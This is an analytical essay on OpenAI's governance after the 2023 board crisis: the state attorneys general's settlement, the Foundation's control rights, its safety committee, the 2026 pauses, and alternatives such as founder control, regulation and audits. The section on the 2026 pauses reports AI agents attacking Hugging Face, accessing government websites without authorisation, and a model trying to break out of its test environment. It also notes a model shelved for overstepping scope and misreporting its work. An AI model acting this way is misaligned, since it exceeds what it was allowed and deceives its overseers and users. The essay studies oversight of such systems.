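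Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 after reading news of the plan. Under state law, she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the proposal, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who was running his own investigation.

In May 2025, OpenAI dropped the plan and said the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Both had an interest in claiming credit, but Taylor also acknowledged that OpenAI changed the plan in discussions with both states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

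OpenAI's biggest response to the crisis was to try to abolish the power its board had used, and state officials stopped it. Delaware was no longer the hands-off regulator that Aprill and colleagues had described. But the officials had unusual leverage because OpenAI wanted their agreement before completing the deal. Since the deal closed, they have had to rely mostly on the conditions they obtained.

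### What the two states secured

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta's office on 27 October 2025. Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the deal and listed similar conditions. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

Under the terms published by the California Attorney General's Office (2025), the OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of the company's shares, Class N, which is unrelated to Anthropic's nonvoting Class N shares. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, it has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Neither state's wording makes the removal power exclusive, so other shareholders might also be able to remove directors, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

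The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create new shares that can vote on directors, with some exceptions for an existing class.

These rules stop investors from diluting the Foundation's control by creating a new kind of share. Investors also have no override like the one Fried and Reiter recommend. Only the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares.

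The company's directors must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, they balance their duties as the directors of any public benefit corporation do. For example, they can consider profit when setting the price of a ChatGPT subscription, but not when deciding whether to release a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

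It's unclear whether a repeat of November 2023 would count as a safety issue. WilmerHale traced the dismissal to lost trust, not product safety, so company directors in the same position today might have to consider what removing Altman would cost shareholders. They could argue that a chief executive who misreports safety reviews is a safety issue, but they would need evidence about the reviews in particular. As directors of the Foundation, the same people would still owe their duty to the mission.

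The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. OpenAI agreed to give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It can therefore act on a danger that no existing test measures, which avoids the main weakness of a narrowly defined veto.

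The states also limited overlap between the two boards. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, though he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the information its directors get. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the chair, who aren't on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on their duties to each organization.

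Unlike Toner and McCauley, the Foundation also has a right to company resources. The company must give it the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree. The Foundation could presumably use this right to have researchers test a claim that management made to the committee.

The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California. The office can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. The company's senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent, and a San Francisco court settles any dispute.

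A right to notice is weaker than a veto. The attorney general would have three weeks to persuade the Foundation's directors to change their minds or to sue them. OpenAI must also give notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but no minimum notice period applies. The public can't enforce any of these requirements, so enforcement depends on how much attention elected officials with many other duties give to one company.

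### How independent is the Foundation?

Page Hedley, the former OpenAI employee who helped organise *Not for Private Gain*, had urged the states to block the restructuring. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, he found two "silver linings" in the result: the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety matters, and the committee's power to halt deployments.

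Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, however, called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That overstates the case, since the nonprofit's board tried to remove Altman. A fairer criticism is that the Foundation's directors may not want to use their powers again after that attempt failed.

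The overlap between the boards makes this more likely. According to OpenAI's announcements, the Foundation's board had 11 members once Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, and all but Christiano and Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the company's directors wrongly backed Altman, the Foundation could replace them, but most of its board members would be voting to replace themselves. Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes for a majority.

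There is a decent argument for some overlap between the two boards. A Foundation board with entirely different members would know only what the company told it, which was the old directors' problem. Directors who sit on both boards see the budgets and product plans. Two boards with no members in common could also spend months fighting each other.

But the states got much of this benefit without the overlap by giving the committee's chair the right to attend company meetings and see the information its directors receive. Extending that right to more Foundation directors would let them leave the company's board without losing access to that information. Christiano already attends on similar terms as a nonvoting observer.

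Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before the one-year deadline and met Delaware's requirement. California's version calls for one "current" Foundation director, in addition to the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and another director would have to give up a company seat. But it might just mean anyone who is a director at the deadline.

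The other common objection is that Altman helped shape the board that oversees him. He negotiated the settlement that installed the first new directors, and McCauley testified that Altman had proposed Taylor as a director months before the crisis. Altman also sits on both boards. OpenAI hasn't published how it chose the later directors, so outsiders can't tell how much influence he had on those choices.

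Christiano is the best evidence that the board isn't simply loyal to Altman. He was one of four safety researchers whom the old board considered in 2023 but never appointed. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years, which he called rough subjective estimates. A board that wanted only friendly members would probably not have chosen someone who publishes such estimates.

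OpenAI also stood to gain from Christiano's reputation, because he joined less than two months after it admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that his decision to join neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The appointment also limits what he can do for the government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he remains an adviser at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, but will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

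Even a very independent committee relies on the company's staff for information. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president. The merger could help, because safety staff who work closely with researchers may catch problems during training. But the people who would tell the committee that a model isn't ready may now answer to the person responsible for building it.

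### The pauses and the shelved model

In 2026, OpenAI slowed its own work several times. These were the first publicly known times when its new structure might have forced it to give something up.

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities, the top level in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

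OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

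In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards."

Days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, she also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily.

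| Decision | Who explained it | Committee's publicly known part |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing Astra work and training, August | The company, with interviews by Altman and a research vice president | None |
| Restarting the largest run, 28 August | The company | None |
| Releasing Astra, September | The company | Had the final say, but has not explained its decision |
| Pausing training, late September | The company | None |
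| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The head of safety systems | None |

OpenAI mentioned neither the committee nor the Foundation in its posts of 18 August and 1 September. Under the framework, an internal advisory group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company's leaders decide what to do, and the committee oversees them. So management probably decided on the pauses itself. The committee may have pressed for them, approved them or only heard about them.

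The committee's approval must have mattered most for the release of Astra. Сизов reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents and that OpenAI didn't answer a question about his views. According to Tech-Now's *Who Is Zico Kolter*, Kolter had earlier declined to say whether the committee had ever blocked a release, citing confidentiality.

Assessing the evidence on Astra required technical judgement. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one attempt in 12 still got past Astra's own refusals, leaving other safeguards to catch it. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56 percent of the time to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, while Astra never did. A director would need to know how realistic these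 tests were before deciding whether the results were good enough. Kolter could ask that himself, and was better equipped to do so than any outside director was in 2023.

The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's managers will accept expense and delay for safety, at least after a public embarrassment. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to research, and that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, the vice president who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

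They are poor evidence about the committee, because a veto matters only when management wants to go ahead and the committee doesn't. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that has ever happened. OpenAI could publish how many times a year the committee has required new safeguards or delayed a release. It has good reason to keep the details secret, since they might reveal weaknesses to attackers, but a yearly count wouldn't reveal any. The count could go in the public report on progress toward its mission that the company has already promised California every year.

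The events of the summer also showed that the committee may not be able to act early enough. Its clearest power is to halt releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The two states gave it oversight of development as well as deployment, and its approval right may extend to training. But the memorandum describes its powers as going "up to and including" halting a release, so it is unclear whether the committee could order the company to stop a training run.

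Some decisions have to be made faster than directors can act. OpenAI's new rules, for example, expect staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. A board committee can instead check that the rule exists, that staff follow it, and that nobody punishes them for false alarms.

### The stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. It said the listing might "be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (quoted in WPXI, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Days after the filing, 42 state attorneys general were investigating its user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Most of those states have no agreement with OpenAI about its governance, so they must be relying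 on their ordinary powers.

Asked in November whether OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027, Brockman said, "I think so," according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*. By December he was telling staff that revenue would be the company's most important business metric. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that annualised revenue had stayed around $50 billion for two months, about 20 percent below the company's internal goal.

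In the same memo, Brockman told staff to accept the pressures of running a disciplined business but resist any that "get in the way of the mission". Sarah Friar, the finance chief, also said that OpenAI would hold back models it thought weren't ready, according to United Daily News (2026). That promise will be harder to keep if holding back a model means missing a revenue target that shareholders can see.

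The Foundation would feel the same pressure. It owns about 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. If the committee halted a release and the company lost a tenth of its value, the Foundation would be $22 billion poorer on paper and would have less to spend on its charitable work. Fried and Reiter's complaint that guardians bear little of the cost they impose is therefore much weaker here than at Ben & Jerry's. But the stake also gives the Foundation's directors a reason unrelated to safety to hesitate before halting a release.

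Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation's Class N shares would let it keep control of the board even if it sold its other shares. With its money invested elsewhere, the Foundation could stop a release without losing money, which should make it freer to act as a guardian. But shareholders would be subject to directors whom they can't elect and who don't share their losses. Bracy's coalition had pressed California to intervene, and she wants the US Securities and Exchange Commission to take up the question before OpenAI's listing.

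OpenAI has not announced any change to the Foundation's rights. Its draft prospectus is still confidential, so investors can't yet check how it describes those rights. If the Foundation agreed to weaken them before the listing, California's attorney general would get at least 21 days' notice, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

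## Founder control, outside audits and law as alternatives to independent directors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed who sits on their boards, but they still depend on outsiders to defend the mission. Fried and Reiter cite a forthcoming paper by Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who argue that directors appointed to serve the public at such companies usually have no shareholders or money behind them, which makes their influence "largely symbolic". That description is too strong for OpenAI's directors, who did dismiss Altman, although he was back within five days.

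People who doubt independent directors would rather rely on a company's founders, on the law, or on outside inspectors.

### Two companies without a mission guardian

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman, then signed the letter demanding his return. Both left OpenAI in 2024 and started AI companies. Gioino reports that neither company adopted a structure with mission guardians.

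Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple, and Daniel Levy, who had also left OpenAI. The company plans to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. In the launch statement, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever created a new AGI startup*, the founders wrote that their "team, investors, and business model are all aligned" with that goal. According to The Washington Times (2024), they expect the business model to insulate safety from commercial pressure. They are relying on having nothing to sell and on choosing sympathetic investors. They have not named anyone who could overrule them or published how they divide the votes.

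Safe Superintelligence's founders also promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", but they would judge for themselves whether it was ahead. Zvi wrote in *AI #69* that Sutskever's statements "tell us nothing meaningful" about how he would make the system safe. OpenAI also had no products at first, but by 2024 it had effectively become a commercial enterprise, in Altman's words "to pay the bills" (Fortune, 2024). The company Sutskever co-founded needs expensive computing power too.

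In spring 2025, The Information described terms from documents sent to potential investors in Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab. Murati's vote on the board would equal all the other directors' votes combined, plus one, so on a board of five she would have five votes and the others would have four in total. In effect, she could veto decisions such as accepting a takeover offer or firing an executive, according to Palazzolo in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*.

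Shareholders would also struggle to replace her. Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*, relayed that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times as many votes as standard shares, so the team could outvote everyone else with just 1% of the shares. The deal hadn't closed at the time and the company declined to comment, so the final terms may differ.

In her first interview since founding the company, Murati reflected on OpenAI and said that governance "should not hinge on one person" and that there should be checks and balances, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). She went on to talk about sharing knowledge and tools widely, so she may have been thinking more about access to the technology than about votes. Still, her remarks are hard to reconcile with a founder being able to win every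 board vote.

### What founder control can and can't fix

The crisis is the best argument for founder control. OpenAI's directors had formal authority but Altman had most of the effective power, and the company nearly collapsed when they conflicted. Founder control gives the authority and the power to the same person. Justin Stevens, who runs the investment firm Overlap Holdings, told Garfinkle that founder-control terms sometimes just put in writing that the founder is in charge anyway.

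Founder control can also protect a cautious founder from investors. Greg Sands of the venture firm Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle that investors collect board seats with each round of funding and may eventually outnumber everyone else. Murati's extra votes prevent that. Founders also usually understand the technology and have the staff's trust, which Toner and McCauley lacked in November 2023. Decisions are also quicker when there are fewer people to persuade. Fried told Gioino that having to win over Anthropic's Trust, or the directors it appoints, can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

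Nnamdi Okike, a co-founder of the venture firm 645 Ventures, objected that a founder who can win every vote makes the board pointless. If Murati misled her directors, as Altman's directors believed he had misled them, they could complain or resign but couldn't remove her, so the company would have to rely on her to recognise when her own judgement was failing.

Founders also disagree about how dangerous AI is. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the petition by AI workers for tools to slow development, while Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued against restricting superintelligence "to a few institutions", according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. Zuckerberg's supervoting shares give him control of Meta, so any director or shareholder who thought he was wrong would have had to persuade him rather than outvote him.

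Founder control does not remove the pressure for profit either. Investors fund startups in stages. According to Fried and Reiter's summary, Weiss (2026) points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that investors can use each new round to push a company to give safety less priority. Garfinkle similarly argued that if a company performs poorly, investors in the next round will ask for more ordinary voting terms. A founder's control is therefore least secure when the company is doing badly and she most needs money.

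Investors may also accept these terms because an offer like the one that defeated OpenAI's board, Microsoft's offer to hire the staff, could limit their losses. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures reasoned that if Thinking Machines failed, a company like Microsoft would probably pay a billion dollars or two to hire the team, so the investors would at least get their money back.

Murati's votes have not stopped her staff from leaving. Meta reportedly began recruiting them aggressively after she rejected its $1 billion takeover offer in 2025, and Observer counted five founding members who had joined Meta. In January 2026, OpenAI hired three more people, including Barret Zoph, a co-founder. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive he would report to, said the move had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). By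 November a third of the team had left, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (2026).

Thinking Machines survived these losses. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) put its valuation at $12 billion in January. It was later in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Its departures were spread over many months, so it had time to replace people, whereas OpenAI's directors faced 700 people threatening to leave at once.

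If OpenAI had used Thinking Machines' reported voting rule in November 2023, with Altman in Murati's place, he would have had six votes against the other directors' five. They could not have removed him, and there would have been no crisis, but they would have learned nothing new about whether he was misleading them. Sharing the votes among the three co-founders on the board wouldn't necessarily have helped, because Altman and Brockman would have outvoted Sutskever. Anthropic's Founder LLC divides its votes among seven people, who could at least outvote a chief executive.

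Sutskever's and Murati's choices are only weak evidence that mission guardians don't work. Few founders willingly let outsiders dismiss them, and both had seen how disruptive a dismissal could be. Their companies may be better evidence of what founders prefer when investors are very eager to invest than of what protects the public.

### The former directors' case for law

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had joined OpenAI's board hoping its approach to governing itself could be a model for other companies, but had concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Business Insider reported that they stood by their decision to dismiss Altman and wanted governments to regulate AI companies. Esgadvocate's *Governance must keep pace with innovation* quotes them as writing that, without outside oversight, self-regulation would prove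 "unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives".

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round, had reached a similar view during the crisis. He told Semafor that it showed the fragility of voluntary governance schemes inspired by effective altruism, and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. His remark carries extra weight because he had supported effective altruist causes and invested in Anthropic, which had a voluntary scheme of its own.

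The former directors had a reason to blame the profit motive, since the other explanation was their own lack of preparation. But their conclusion that the public shouldn't depend on boards alone holds whether the cause was greed, loyalty or bad planning, because a board with almost every legal power lost in five days.

Law has two advantages over even a very good board. First, it can bind every company at once. Fried and Reiter doubt that mission guardians at one or two companies do society much good, because competitors without them will quickly pursue whatever the guarded companies give up. Second, employees can't escape a law by changing jobs. A rule on testing advanced models would still have applied to OpenAI's staff if they had moved to Microsoft.

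Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied for OpenAI later that week. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024), they insisted that the board was taking commensurate steps on safety. They disputed the former directors' account of Altman, who was then helping to lead OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee, but they didn't oppose regulation. Altman himself had asked senators a year earlier for licensing or registration requirements on powerful models.

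OpenAI has continued to endorse regulation in principle. In a statement that MLex published, it argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation. This position is close to what Toner and McCauley wanted. But in August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level.

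Toner urged Congress to make developers of high-stakes systems disclose how they train, test and internally use them, along with any incidents, according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*. She also wanted Congress to require audits for some systems and let a federal authority license the auditors.

Rules like these would have given OpenAI's directors better information in 2023. If the company had been obliged to report its safety tests and internal use of models, its reports should have shown whether GPT-4 had gone through the required reviews. Lying in those reports would also have been riskier than lying to a director, because lying to a federal agency can be a crime. Staff might have believed a regulator's finding more readily than the board's one-sentence explanation. A regulator with the right powers could also have delayed a release while the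 directors investigated.

None of Toner's proposals would have let a regulator replace Altman. Lawmakers could grant that power, and US bank regulators can already remove a bank's executives for serious misconduct. But those regulators have to prove their case, which takes time, and much of what OpenAI's directors complained about wasn't clearly illegal. An official who could dismiss the head of an AI company for being evasive with his board would have a dangerous amount of discretion.

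Fried and Reiter also point out that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so fast. This is a good reason to keep some oversight inside companies, where people can see new systems before regulators have written rules for them.

### Auditors and evaluators

Outside checking doesn't need officials to decide in advance exactly what safe development requires. In a TED talk, Toner called for "AI auditors" so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", as OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies* reported. By autumn 2026, there were several versions of this idea:

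- Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits.
- Under the White House accord of 29 September, signed by six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, each company is to have an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.
- Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who assess its work from inside the company, in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this.

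The table estimates what each could have given OpenAI's directors in November 2023.

| Measure | Information | Credibility with staff | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | Missed safety reviews, perhaps months afterwards | Considerable, if staff could read the findings | None, unless the law made a release depend on the audit |
| Auditor reporting to a board committee | The same, with directors able to ask follow-up questions | Considerable, if directors had hired the auditor | The committee could ask management to wait |
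| Embedded evaluators | Missed reviews soon after they happened | Probably the most, because staff would know them | They could raise an alarm, but management could carry on |

An embedded evaluator with access to the records of OpenAI's deployment safety board could have checked McCauley's three complaints about Altman's handling of safety reviews, but not whether Altman had invented McCauley's opinion of Toner, because that depended on private conversations.

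An evaluator's report on the safety reviews would also have given the directors a source other than Murati and let them describe at least one serious problem without naming any employee. It might have persuaded some staff to wait before signing the letter.

Outside checks work only if the chief executive doesn't control the people doing them. Sarbanes-Oxley makes a listed company's audit committee responsible for hiring and overseeing its financial auditor, because managers who choose their own auditor can also replace one who asks awkward questions. Auditors of AI companies need the same protection. Embedded evaluators may need more, since a company that lets them in voluntarily can also end their access.

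Evaluators would also need a contract that lets them speak to directors without management's permission, and a rule about when they may speak to the public. If evaluators had found a problem at OpenAI but owed confidentiality to Altman, they could not have told Toner and McCauley about it.

### Who acts on the findings

Defenders of independent directors can reply that outside rules still need somebody inside the company to act on them. Lawfare published a version of this argument, saying that a chief executive will get rid of any internal safety team unless the company's basic structure gives someone the power to counterbalance him. The article estimated that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the old board was replaced. It recommended keeping a board or trust at the top and adding safety bodies that report directly to it, outside the chief executive's control.

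Law can replace directors' judgment on some questions. If a regulator must approve a model before release, it can refuse even when the board wants to go ahead. This works for dangers that rules can describe and tests can measure, and it may be better than relying on a few part-time directors. It works much less well when the problem is the chief executive's honesty. Even after WilmerHale's review, the decision to keep Altman fell to OpenAI's new directors.

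The White House accord also depends on directors, since it pairs the external auditor with a board committee. At OpenAI, the two attorneys general chose to work through the Foundation's directors instead of running the safety reviews themselves. Both arrangements rely on directors to act on bad reports.

Outside audits would be much weaker at a company its founder controls. Under Thinking Machines' reported terms, Murati could outvote all her directors even if an auditor told them she had misled them. The auditor would then have to go to a regulator or the public, and would need the legal right to do so.
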